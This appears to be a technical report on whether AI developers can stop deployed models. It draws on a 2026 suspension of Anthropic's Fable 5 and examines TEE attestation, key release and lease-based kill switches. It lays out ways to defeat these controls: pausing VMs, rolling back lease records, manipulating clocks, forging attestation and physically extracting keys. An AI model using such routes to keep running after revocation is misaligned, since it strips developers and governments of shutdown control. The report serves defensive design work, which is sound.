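| 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic's interface refuses the script's next request |
| June 13, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 through its service are failing |

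Anthropic therefore took 4 hours and 38 minutes to cut off this user's access through its own interface. The user received an ordinary error message that Fable 5 was unavailable, with a recommendation to use an older model, Opus 4.8.

The time at which Bedrock began refusing customers is less certain, because the AWS notice records Anthropic's request but not when access ended. AWS posted the notice 4 hours and 5 minutes after the order, and 33 minutes before Anthropic cut Willison off. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves a copy, in which AWS wrote that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. This wording fits the arrangement on Bedrock, where Anthropic could only ask AWS to revoke access.

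GitHub (2026), a Microsoft company, stated in an editor's note dated June 12 that it had also suspended Fable 5 across every version of its programming assistant, Copilot. Google Cloud's release notes list the model's arrival on June 9 but have no entry for its suspension that month. But Anthropic promised on June 30 to "re-enable" access on Google Cloud and on Microsoft's Foundry, so access must have ended on both, though how quickly is harder to establish.

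Netlify marked its incident as resolved on June 15, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable for another two weeks. A status notice appears to record what a company has decided to do about a problem, and is weak evidence of whether a model is running.

### How the models came back

The government relented in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases.

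The government lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to its own products the next day and to partners' clouds "as quickly as possible".

Access to the model on Bedrock returned unevenly. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's services, describes tests on the afternoon of July 1, Japan time. AWS listed the model as active in five regions. A request through one interface succeeded when routed only within the United States, but requests routed worldwide produced errors. Another interface, Bedrock Mantle, returned a message that the model did not exist. Classmethod had not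 tried Mantle before the suspension, so that failure may have been unrelated to it. Because results can differ by interface and route, someone checking a shutdown would have to try every interface in every region. Even if every request failed, that would not show whether the model was still loaded in the machines' memory.

### Access ended and the weights survived

The suspension is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a very widely used model from its own service and from cooperating partners on a Friday evening with no warning. It is not evidence that a developer can shut a model down completely. Anthropic later brought the model back, so at least one copy of the weights must have survived. By June 30, some US organisations could use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 was still closed to the public. The two share an underlying model, so that model was in use while Fable 5 was unavailable.

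The order concerned access by certain people, so it didn't require anyone to erase anything. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the AWS notice mentions deleting the copies on Bedrock or stopping the programs that ran them. The model's quick return to Bedrock is only weak evidence that AWS kept its copies throughout, because Anthropic could have sent the file again in well under a day.

The episode also did not test an unwilling operator. Amazon's own researchers had written the report that prompted the order, so its cloud business was unlikely to insist on keeping the model available. AWS, GitHub and the others had a request from the developer, backed by a government order, and no obvious reason to refuse.

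### Why a partner will usually cooperate

There is good reason to expect the same from large cloud companies in future, because partners already carry out conditions that developers attach to their models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers will supply a model only if Amazon's staff review how customers use it, and AWS does so without showing the developer any of the content. AWS also notes that Anthropic has designated Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", with rules on data retention, safety review and access that apply wherever it is offered. A partner that accepts such terms could also accept a duty to withdraw a model on demand. In June, neither Anthropic nor AWS publicly cited such a contractual duty, so it is unclear from their statements whether AWS had to comply or chose to.

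A cloud partner also has a commercial interest in honoring a withdrawal request. If it ignored one, it could lose access to the developer's next model, which its customers will want. It would also alarm businesses that trust it with their data, since they too rely on it to follow instructions.

Legal orders seem to work even when requests have failed. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted the Trump administration's requests to take Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic complied within hours once it was ordered to. A government with authority over the cloud partner could also order the partner itself to act, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow such orders to some hosting companies.

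Together, these reasons make a company very likely to cooperate if it is solvent, answers to the same government as the developer, and controls its own systems, but each of those conditions can fail.

Smaller hosting companies are more likely to become insolvent than AWS. If a partner becomes insolvent, its managers may lose control to an official whose job is to recover money for creditors. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing also blocks most attempts to take control of the company's property unless the court permits them, so a developer might have to persuade a judge before it could enforce even a clear contractual right to have its weights deleted. In the meantime, the engineers who knew where the backups were might leave, and someone might sell the servers with the drives still in them.

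A partner may also receive conflicting orders from two countries. After its return, Fable 5 was active on Bedrock in Ireland and Japan as well as the United States. A US agency could order AWS to delete the weights everywhere while an Irish court ordered it to preserve them as evidence, or while another government required it to keep the service running because that country's hospitals depended on it. AWS could not obey both orders, and its contract with the developer would not settle which one to follow.

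An administrator's account lets its user start programs, read storage and change permissions. An attacker who took one over could reopen the interface after the partner had closed it, or copy the weights to another machine. A dishonest employee could do the same. A script like Willison's would detect a reopened public interface, but not a private one. On Bedrock, Anthropic would depend on AWS to discover the intrusion.

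An honest and competent partner can still overlook a replica. On June 10, Classmethod found Fable 5 active in two AWS regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. On July 1, it found five active regions, and Stockholm was not among them. An active region may not store the weights, because AWS can pass requests from one region to another. But an engineer who used the July list to delete copies would have missed any copy in Stockholm, and Anthropic could not have checked because it cannot enter the accounts.

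## How can encrypted weights be made to stop on a customer's machines?

A developer has even less access to a customer's server room than Anthropic has to AWS's accounts. But if it delivers the weights encrypted, it can control which machines start the model by setting conditions for releasing the key. Stopping a machine that is already running the model also requires a permission that expires unless the developer renews it.

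### Where the readable weights sit

The weights have to be decrypted while the model runs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, notes that techniques for computing on encrypted numbers are still too immature for large models. On an ordinary server, the customer's administrators could copy the decrypted weights from memory, and withholding the decryption key would then not stop them from running the model.

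A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's operator while they are in use. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory and disables the debugging tools that would let someone watch it run. Current server processors from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) in this way. According to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a company that sells access to language models, protected programs run as usual while the hardware prevents the host's software from reading their memory.

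The GPU, the chip that does most of a language model's arithmetic, needs the same protection because the weights pass through its memory too. NVIDIA's H100 has this protection built in. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the processor decrypts the weights inside its own TEE and encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them in its private memory. Their paper does not cover the links between GPUs, although a model like Kimi K3 depends on those links because it needs eight GPUs.

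The developer also has to check remotely that the customer has switched the protection on. Remote attestation makes this possible by having the hardware produce a signed report of which hardware and software are running. The report identifies software by its *measurement*, a short fingerprint calculated from the program that changes if even one byte of the program changes. Key release means handing over the decryption key only after such a report has met a stated policy. Confidential computing means running a workload inside an attested TEE.

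### From an encrypted file to a running model

NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture, a recommended design that other companies can build from, for running a developer's model on a customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* puts the work in roughly this order:

1. The developer encrypts the weights.
2. It builds and signs the *guest image*, the complete software that will run inside the protected virtual machine.
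3. It writes the key-release policy, which lists the software and hardware it approves, and loads the key and the policy into a key server.
4. The operator of the customer's machines prepares the firmware, switches the GPU into its confidential mode and starts the virtual machine from the developer's image.
5. A program called the verifier sends the virtual machine a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once. Software in the virtual machine then collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU, together with the measurements of the image, and ties all of it to that nonce.
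6. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects evidence that is out of date, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and a GPU in an unapproved state.
7. The key server confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded, then sends the key over a secure channel.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and begins to accept requests.

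The nonce prevents the operator from recording a good report today and presenting it again next month. The operator could also try forwarding a genuine report from an approved machine and collecting the key on an unapproved one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic block this by having the protected program create a new public and private key pair and include the public key in its signed report. The key server encrypts the model's key with that public key. Only the program that made the report has the matching private key, so whoever forwarded the report cannot decrypt the model's key.

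NVIDIA also describes a version for containers, a lighter way of packaging software. Its *Workload and Model Lifecycle* has the developer leave unnecessary packages out of the image and disable interactive administrator access. An administrator who could log in to the protected machine would be inside the barrier, where the weights are readable.

### What each signature proves

Several parties sign things in this process, and each signature proves something fairly narrow.

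| What carries the signature | What a valid signature proves | Whom the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nobody has changed the files since the signer signed them | Whoever holds the signing key |
| The guest image | The developer approved this software | Its own programmers and build system |
| The policy | The signers agreed to these conditions | The signers, and whoever configures the key server |
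| The processor's report | A genuine processor measured this software when it started | The processor's maker, such as Intel or AMD |
| The GPU's report | A genuine GPU is running with its protection switched on | NVIDIA |

The signature on the weights covers a list of files. In the format that OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, published for AI models, this list gives a fingerprint of every file in the bundle. If the signature or any fingerprint doesn't match, someone may have altered the model. A processor's attestation report does not replace this check. Tinfoil, a company that hosts models in TEEs, points out that attestation covers the code and configuration present at start-up, but a program usually loads the weights from disk afterwards.

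The signature on the image deserves more suspicion than the others, because the approved software handles the readable weights. If an attacker has tampered with the build system that turns source code into a working program, the program can differ from the code the developer inspected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, among other methods, a fully reproducible build, in which two parties build the program separately and check that the results match exactly. A program that matches its source code can still contain a mistake. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026), by Imran Siddique of the confidential computing company OPAQUE, warns that if an approved program has a function for exporting data, attestation does not remove it.

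The hardware reports depend on secret signing keys inside the chips. An attacker who extracts one can produce signatures that look exactly like genuine ones (Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026). The next section examines how an owner with physical access to the machine might extract a key. The rest of this section assumes the hardware works as its makers intend.

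### A running model no longer needs the key

In NVIDIA's flow, attestation makes the business agreement enforceable, as the company says, but only when the model starts. The flow ends when the model begins to accept requests, and it includes no later check.

Suppose the developer releases the key to a customer's machine on Monday and decides on Tuesday that the customer must stop. The developer tells the key server to refuse all further requests, so a machine that starts on Wednesday will get no key. But the machine that started on Monday already has the decrypted weights in memory, and it can keep running the model until someone ends the program or the power fails, perhaps for months. Until then, the customer can use the weights as much as it likes, though it cannot copy them out.

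NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that the operator can still switch the machine off, block its network or refuse to start it. These powers belong to the customer's side, so they don't help if the customer refuses to stop the model. The document also gives the developer no access to the customer's infrastructure or operational logs, so the developer may be unable to see whether the model is still running after a revocation.

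As an extra precaution for particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This makes the key harder to steal. It is possible only because a running model doesn't need the key server, which also means that turning the server off won't stop the model.

### Who controls the key server

The developer may not even be able to refuse new keys. In NVIDIA's design, the developer loads its keys into a key server on the customer's premises. A separate authority, which by default does not administer the host machines, controls the release of keys. NVIDIA warns that the design does not protect against a compromised administrator of key release. If the customer's staff fill that role, the developer can revoke a key only by asking the customer to change a setting.

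Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places for the key server. The most convenient is the cloud company's key service, in the developer's account. However, an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could gain the right to decrypt with one edit to the policy, and the cloud company could also, in principle, bypass the policy. The second option is a server on the developer's machine. This removes the cloud company's power over the key, but the developer has to build the server securely, check attestation reports correctly and protect a connection over the internet. The third option is to put the key server inside the TEE, so the key never leaves protected memory. RAND, a US research organisation, effectively requires this for models that need its two highest levels of security.

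The paper compares these options by how well they keep the weights secret, but they rank differently for shutdown. A key server on the developer's own machine makes it easiest to cut off a revoked customer, since the developer can change the server's policy without anyone else's cooperation. A key server sealed inside a TEE at the customer's site may guard the key better, but it will keep releasing keys under its old policy unless its software also requires regular permission from the developer.

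### Permission that runs out

A *lease* is permission to run that expires after a fixed time unless the developer renews it. The protected program requests a lease from the developer's licence server when it starts and again at regular intervals. If the lease runs out, the program stops responding and erases what it holds.

If the customer removes this check from the program, attestation will show a different measurement. The policy does not list that measurement, so the key server will not send the key. The lease therefore depends on the same approval that protects the weights at the start. The lease also makes bugs in the approved program more serious, because a program with a bug that skips the check would still pass attestation every time.

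A lease also stops the model when the developer's messages don't arrive. If the developer instead had to send each machine an order to stop, a customer could block the order by disconnecting a cable. Sirraya Labs' *Lease Cap*, a proposal for permissions in unreliable networks, uses the term "zombie capability" for a permission that still works after being withdrawn because the notice never arrived. With a lease, disconnecting the cable prevents renewal, so the model stops when the current lease ends. The developer also learns from each renewal request that a copy is running.

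### A 60-minute lease renewed every 30 minutes

Take a machine that obtains a 60-minute lease at noon, good until 1:00 p.m. At 12:30 it asks for another, which runs until 1:30.

If the developer revokes the customer at 12:29, the licence server refuses the 12:30 request, but the machine still has the lease from noon and can run until 1:00, 31 minutes after the revocation. If the developer waits until 12:31, the machine has just renewed and can run until 1:30, 59 minutes after the revocation. A revoked machine on this schedule can run for between 30 and 60 minutes, and for 45 on average if the revocation comes at a random moment.

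The developer can stop the machine sooner if the customer cooperates. The licence server can answer a renewal request with a signed order to stop, and the program can shut down at once instead of using up its lease. The machine would then stop at its next request, within 30 minutes. An uncooperative operator can block the order, so the developer can promise only that the machine will stop by the time its lease expires.

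Let L be the length of the lease, E the most by which the machine's clock can delay the expiry, and W the time the program needs to stop its work and clear its memory. The longest time T for which a revoked copy can run is then

T = L + E + W

With a 60-minute lease, one minute of clock error and two minutes to stop, T is 63 minutes. The formula holds only under these assumptions:

1. After the revocation, no licence server grants the customer a new lease, and nobody else can issue one.
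2. The approved program checks its lease and stops when the lease expires.
3. The operator cannot slow the clock by more than E or make an old lease valid again.
4. The hardware keeps the key and the weights secret, and the customer has no readable copy from another source.

The program should count the lease from the moment it sent the request to the licence server. If it counted from the moment the answer arrived, an operator could hold the answer back for three hours, and the machine would then begin a fresh 60 minutes long after the revocation. The server grants the lease after the request is sent, so a lease counted from the request ends within 60 minutes of the grant, apart from clock error. If the clock runs 1% slow, 60 minutes on the clock take 60 / 0.99, or about 60.6 minutes, so E is about 36 seconds.

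W could be long if the program lets running jobs finish instead of killing them. If an agent's task takes six hours, W is six hours. Erasing the key is also not enough by itself, because the decrypted weights stay in memory until the program clears them or the virtual machine ends.

Leases expire without any message being delivered, so the bound T is the same for 100 machines as for one, whereas a stop order is less likely to reach every machine as their number grows. But machines that run the same approved image share its faults, so a bug in the lease check could keep all of them running.

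### Clocks, pauses and restored disks

The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because the operator controls the virtual machine's host. If the program takes the time from the host, the operator can set the clock back an hour every hour and the lease will never expire. The Agentic AI Foundation article therefore tells anyone deploying leases to connect them to "a suitable time source".

The developer's server could send signed timestamps, but the operator can block those as well. The program needs a way to measure the time since the last timestamp, such as a processor counter that the host cannot slow down.

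An operator can usually pause a virtual machine and resume it later. If the lease counter also stops during the pause, the model can run long after the developer believes every copy has shut down. For example, an operator who pauses a machine with 50 minutes left on its lease could resume it three weeks later and run the model for those 50 minutes. To prevent this, the counter has to keep running while the machine is paused.

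An operator may also try to restore an old state. If the program writes "lease valid until 1:00" or "40 requests left" to a disk, the operator can copy the disk and restore the copy after the program has updated the record. The old record will still have a valid signature. A hardware counter that can only go up lets the program detect an outdated record. A simpler remedy is to keep the lease and the key only in protected memory. A restart then erases both, and the program has to pass attestation again and request a new lease and key from the developer.

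The developer also has to remove an approved image's measurement from the policy if it finds a flaw in that image. Otherwise, an attacker can deliberately start the flawed version and break into it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" (an enclave is another word for a TEE). Their remedy is to withdraw the flawed version's access to the key, which prevents new starts. A lease would also stop copies that are already running, if the licence server checks the measurement again at each renewal.

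### Fast shutdown and surviving an outage

If the licence server fails, an honest customer's machine can stop even though nobody revoked anything. On the 60-minute schedule, suppose the server goes down at 12:29, just before the machine tries to renew. The machine keeps retrying until its lease expires at 1:00 and then stops, so an outage of a little over 30 minutes is enough to stop it. If the outage begins just after a renewal, the machine lasts almost 60 minutes.

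If a developer has many customers and their renewals are spread evenly across the half hour, an outage of D minutes, where D is between 30 and 60, stops a fraction (D − 30) / 30 of the customers' machines. A 45-minute outage stops half of them, and a 60-minute outage stops them all. Each stopped machine must then pass attestation again and reload the weights, which can take tens of minutes for a model as large as Kimi K3.

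If R is the time between renewals, every machine survives an outage of up to

A = L − R

as long as it retries throughout and the server answers promptly once it returns. Substituting L = A + R into the earlier formula gives T = A + R + E + W. So T is always greater than A. A developer that wants its customers to survive a 24-hour outage has to accept that a revoked customer may run for more than 24 hours.

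| Lease | Renewal every | Longest run after revocation, before E and W | Outage that every honest customer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days |

The second and third rows show that renewing more often helps honest customers without slowing a shutdown. It also puts little load on the licence server, since a thousand machines that renew every minute produce about 17 requests a second. But no schedule can raise A above L, because the protected program cannot distinguish a broken licence server from a disconnected cable. Any rule that lets it continue when the server is broken also lets it continue when the cable is disconnected.

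A developer can make outages rarer by running several licence servers in different places. It then has to send each revocation to all of them, and T starts when the last one receives it. Each server is also another machine from which an attacker might obtain leases.

A customer that allows no outside connections could run a licence server on its own premises, protected by a TEE and subject to a longer lease from the developer. If the local server's lease lasts 24 hours and it issues 60-minute leases to machines, a machine could run for up to 25 hours after a revocation, because the server might issue its last lease just before its own expires. The developer can cut this to 24 hours by requiring every machine's lease to end no later than the server's.

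Leases also make customers depend on the developer's licence server. If the developer goes bankrupt and nobody pays for the server, every customer's model stops when its current lease expires. An attacker could cause the same shutdown by flooding the server with traffic for long enough. A hospital or a government may therefore reasonably object to a 5-minute lease, and the developer may have to either accept a longer lease, which makes shutdown slower, or lose the customer.

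### A prototype, a design paper and a draft standard

Three published projects come close to what this section describes, but not all of them can stop a model that is already running.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and Mithril Security, a startup, built a working off-switch in 2023. In their scenario, a "custodian" lends a model to a "borrower" who runs it on its own machines. The custodian checks an attestation report, then sends the model to a TEE on the borrower's server. According to Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, the protected program checks with the custodian's server before each inference that some of an agreed budget of requests remains. If the custodian turns its server off, every further request fails.

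This amounts to a lease that lasts for one request. The model stops being useful almost at once, and the borrower needs no trusted clock because the program doesn't have to measure how much time has passed. But even a brief outage stops the borrower from using the model. The off-switch also blocks requests without necessarily erasing the model from protected memory, so it relies on the program to keep refusing them.

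The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a medical-imaging model, on an Intel processor with an older kind of TEE called SGX, and did not use a GPU. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) acknowledges that the prototype may not be deployable as it stands, because of its performance and because some hardware attacks still need countermeasures. Mithril has since stopped maintaining BlindAI, the software the prototype was built on.

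The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out design principles and includes no software. It covers the confidential computing services of AWS, Google and Microsoft, and GPUs with or without their own TEE. It discusses key protection in more depth than the other two projects, including who can edit the policy and how an attacker might compromise the build. However, it describes no lease and no way to revoke a program that has already decrypted the weights. A developer that followed it exactly could prevent a restart but would have to rely on the operator to end the current run.

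OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), released in September 2026, includes a lease. A manifest is a file that identifies the weights and states the conditions for decrypting them. The developer signs it together with a custodian, who runs the key-release service. According to the Agentic AI Foundation article, the protected program must renew its authorisation on a set schedule under this lease. If the program doesn't renew, the specification requires it to stop serving the model and wipe its key.

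WCM is at an early stage. Help Net Security describes a developer preview with a specification, a software kit and 91 test cases. OPAQUE says it has carried out the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. This is the company's claim about its own product, and it concerns the release of the key. Help Net Security mentions no hardware test in which a model stopped after losing its lease.

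Outsiders can check less than that, because the public example runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder instead of a real key. Siddique reports that the program released the placeholder when the measurement was approved and refused when it had been changed. This tests the policy's logic, but the example loads no weights and uses no TEE. The 91 test cases also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Siddique cautions that a state change in a Python program does not prove that the machine has erased its memory.

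| | Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Weight Custody Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity | Prototype from 2023, on software that Mithril no longer maintains | Design paper from 2025 | Developer preview from 2026, before version 1.0 |
| Hardware | Intel SGX, no GPU | Principles for several cloud TEEs and for GPUs | NVIDIA H100, AMD and Intel servers, according to OPAQUE |
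| Measured slowdown | No figure, though its makers name performance as an obstacle | No figure | No figure in Help Net Security's report |
| Can it stop a running model? | Yes, by refusing the next request | No, it guards the key | Yes in the specification, when the lease lapses |

The missing slowdown figures matter because a customer that finds the protected version too slow or too expensive will press for readable weights instead. Encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU adds some work to every request, while renewing a lease takes very little. Most of the overhead probably comes from the TEE, so a developer that already uses one to keep its weights secret could add leases with little extra overhead.

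Of the three, only the 2023 prototype has a public demonstration of a model on protected hardware that stops answering because the custodian has withdrawn permission. The demonstration used a specialised model on a single processor. Before promising customers or regulators a 63-minute shutdown for a model the size of Kimi K3, a developer would have to test it by withholding a renewal from a full eight-GPU server, blocking the server's network, and timing how long the model kept running.

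## Can the machine's owner defeat that protection?

An owner with enough skill, money and time can probably defeat it. The 63-minute limit in the previous section depends on the hardware keeping the key and the weights secret. The hardware's makers don't promise that secrecy against someone who can open the server and work on its parts. Since 2025, researchers with physical access have defeated some of the protections in recent Intel and AMD server processors.

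### What possession adds

A remote intruder has to break in through software, and loses access if someone notices and disconnects the machine. An owner can take the server out of service, move it to a private room and work on it for months. If an attempt crashes the machine, the owner can restart it and try again, or practise on a second server of the same model.

The owner also controls the power supply, memory modules and network cable that the processor depends on. The developer sees only what the machine sends it, such as attestation reports and lease renewal requests. The owner decides whether the room is filmed and who sees the recordings.

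The attacker could also be a thief who steals the server or a government that seizes it, since either would possess the machine as the customer's management does. A dishonest technician also has physical access, but usually less time and privacy.

### What the chipmakers promise

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a page for prospective customers, advertises protection that keeps models secure on a customer's own premises. NVIDIA's technical documents describe more limited protection. According to its *Trust & Threat Model*, an administrator of the host machine should not be able to read the weights in memory, take them unencrypted from a disk or attach ordinary debugging tools, but the design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels (indirect clues, such as timing, that can reveal a secret).

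*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) distinguishes "basic" physical attacks, which the GPUs should withstand, from "sophisticated" ones, which they are not designed to stop. The basic attacks include eavesdropping on the connections between chips or between a chip and its memory. But NVIDIA depends on an Intel or AMD processor to protect the server's main memory, and those companies also limit which attacks their processors are meant to protect against.

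Intel's white paper on TDX, its technology for protecting virtual machines, claims some defence against physical attacks on memory but excludes replay, in which an attacker restores an earlier copy of the memory's contents. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, includes memory probing among the "simple" physical attacks that TDX should resist. AMD (2020) says that its equivalent, SEV-SNP, can block certain attacks in which someone analyses memory chips offline, but excludes attacks on the memory connection while the virtual machine is running. AMD called these attacks very complex and said they required significant local access and resources, but a customer with the server in its own building already has that access.

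These limits suit the purpose for which the companies developed the technology. AMD describes cloud customers who want to protect their virtual machines from the cloud's administrators. Google, which reviewed TDX, describes its main concern as a malicious or compromised host, meaning the software around the protected virtual machine. A large cloud company also has its own reasons to guard its buildings. But a developer that sends encrypted weights to a customer may need protection from the person who controls physical access to the server.

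Some researchers who design protection for models also exclude physical attacks. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, call these attacks significant threats but leave them out of scope. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, assume an attacker with physical access to the host. But their prototype left the links between AI chips unencrypted, and they assume that nobody can extract secrets from inside the chip's package.

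Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that RAND's two highest security levels, meant for models with dangerous capabilities, require a TEE with protections against physical attacks. An ordinary server whose makers do not claim to protect against many of those attacks would seem to need further protection to qualify.

### What researchers have shown since 2025

Two university teams separately defeated protections in SGX, the kind of TEE that the 2023 off-switch used. One team came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, the other from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Intel acknowledged that both methods could expose SGX's attestation keys, the secret keys a machine uses to sign its reports.

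Researchers soon did related work on newer products. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both concern protected virtual machines, and the second covers servers with DDR5, a recent generation of memory. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel responds to the same DDR5 research. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a separate flaw that could let an attacker run code on the small security processor that SEV-SNP relies on.

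| Notice | Products | Access the attacker needs | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, on the two SGX attacks | 3rd Gen Xeon | Direct access to the memory hardware | Out of scope; a feature of newer processors helps against one attack |
| AMD, September 30, 2025 | SEV-SNP | High software privileges and access to the motherboard | Out of scope; no fix planned |
| AMD, October 28, 2025 | SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers | Physical access | Out of scope; no fix planned |
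| Intel, October 28, 2025 | 4th and 5th Gen Xeon, Xeon 6 | Physical access | Out of scope, as before |
| AMD, August 11, 2026 | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005, and embedded versions | Physical access | Out of scope, but AMD issued fixes |

SecurityWeek quotes the DDR5 researchers as saying that their attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because NVIDIA's system relies on the processor's protected virtual machine. On the H100, the GPU's memory is harder to reach because it shares a package with the chip, but an attacker who can forge attestation may not need to reach it. The key server could accept a forged report that an unprotected machine is running the approved image inside a TEE, and would then send that machine the key.

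None of these notices reports an attack outside a laboratory or the theft of a large model. They do show that university researchers can carry out attacks that the threat models exclude.

### What a repair can reach

A patch can correct a mistake in firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. For the flaw it announced in August 2026, AMD released the first fixes on November 10, 2025, and the last one it lists on April 13, 2026. An owner who wants to exploit such a flaw will not install the patch, so the developer has to refuse to release keys or renew leases to a machine running the old firmware, as it would for a flawed software image.

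A patch is less useful when the weakness is in the memory encryption itself. Intel says the encryption in the affected SGX systems gives limited secrecy against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. In Intel's TCB Recovery process, an updated machine receives a new attestation key so that others can tell it has the update. This helps only if the update fixed the weakness that exposed the old key; otherwise, the owner can extract the new key in the same way.

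Revoking a chip's attestation key makes verifiers reject its reports. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each H100 and destroys all other copies during manufacture. Before using a GPU, the protected virtual machine should check the GPU's certificate against a revocation list. Since the owner cannot replace the key, a GPU whose key has been revoked can effectively no longer be used for confidential work.

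Revoking a single chip requires knowing which one to revoke, and an owner who extracts a key quietly gives no reason for suspicion. NVIDIA warns that sites without an outside connection may also be using an out-of-date revocation list. A manufacturer could revoke every chip of a vulnerable type, but that would also cut off the honest customers who use it.

Replacing the hardware can remove a weakness that a patch cannot. In an eight-GPU Hopper server (the H100's generation), data travels between the GPUs unencrypted, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, while the later Blackwell generation encrypts it. But newer hardware can still have other weaknesses. Intel recommended a memory-integrity feature on 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6 as extra protection against the method from Leuven and Birmingham. In its October notice, Intel listed both generations among those to which the Georgia Tech and Purdue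 researchers had extended their work. A customer that bought new servers because of the earlier advice might have been protected against the first method but still exposed to the second.

All of these repairs affect only future attempts. Once an owner has extracted the weights, no later revocation can stop the unprotected copy. The original server may continue to renew its lease on schedule, so the developer may never learn of the theft. The protection has to hold at every site for as long as the weights are there, because one successful extraction is enough to defeat it.

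### Fifty sites for three years

Suppose that a developer sends encrypted weights to 50 customers, each with one site, and that each site has a 1% chance per year of an extraction. The 1% is an assumption for illustration, not an estimate. If the sites are independent and the rate stays the same, the chance of at least one extraction is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

where p is the yearly chance at one site, n the number of sites and t the number of years. Here P = 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. A risk that looks small to each customer becomes a probable leak for the developer.

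| Sites | Chance of a leak in three years, at 1% per site per year | At 0.1% per site per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 78% | 14% |
| 100 | 95% | 26% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 45% |

To keep the three-year risk across 50 sites below 1%, the developer would need to keep the yearly risk at each site to no more than about 0.0067%, or 1 in 15,000. It would be very hard to show that a site is this secure. An outsider would have trouble judging even how much security the GPU provides. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

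The sites are unlikely to be independent. They may all use the same processors and software image, and the same technicians may service several of them. Once someone publishes a working attack, the risk rises at every site with the vulnerable hardware.

If the risks at different sites are correlated, a leak can be less likely for the same average risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the hardware is strong, with a yearly risk of 0.1% per site, and a 10% chance that it is weak, with a yearly risk of 9.1% per site. The average is still 1%. Over three years, the chance of a leak from at least one of 50 sites is about 14% if the hardware is strong and nearly 100% if it is weak. The overall chance is 0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 23%, compared with 78% for independent sites.

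That lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because if the hardware turns out to be weak, a leak is almost certain and about 12 of the 50 sites would lose the weights within three years. Choosing customers carefully would do little to reduce this shared risk. The developer could use several types of processor, but then a serious flaw in any of them could release the weights.

### The defenders' case

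The chipmakers leave physical protection to whoever runs the site. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the owner physically protects the machine. TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed, letting hackers infilitrate your devices* reports that AMD recommended good physical security and memory modules with locked settings after an earlier flaw, which AMD describes in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. Several measures could make extraction less likely, while others mainly help the developer identify who was responsible.

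Guards make a successful attack less likely if they can keep the attacker away from the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks, although they say the highest level of trust requires more. These measures work well against a thief or a lone employee, but do little against the customer's management if the guards work for the customer. A developer worried about the customer could require an independent data centre to house the machines, with guards who take orders from neither the developer nor the customer.

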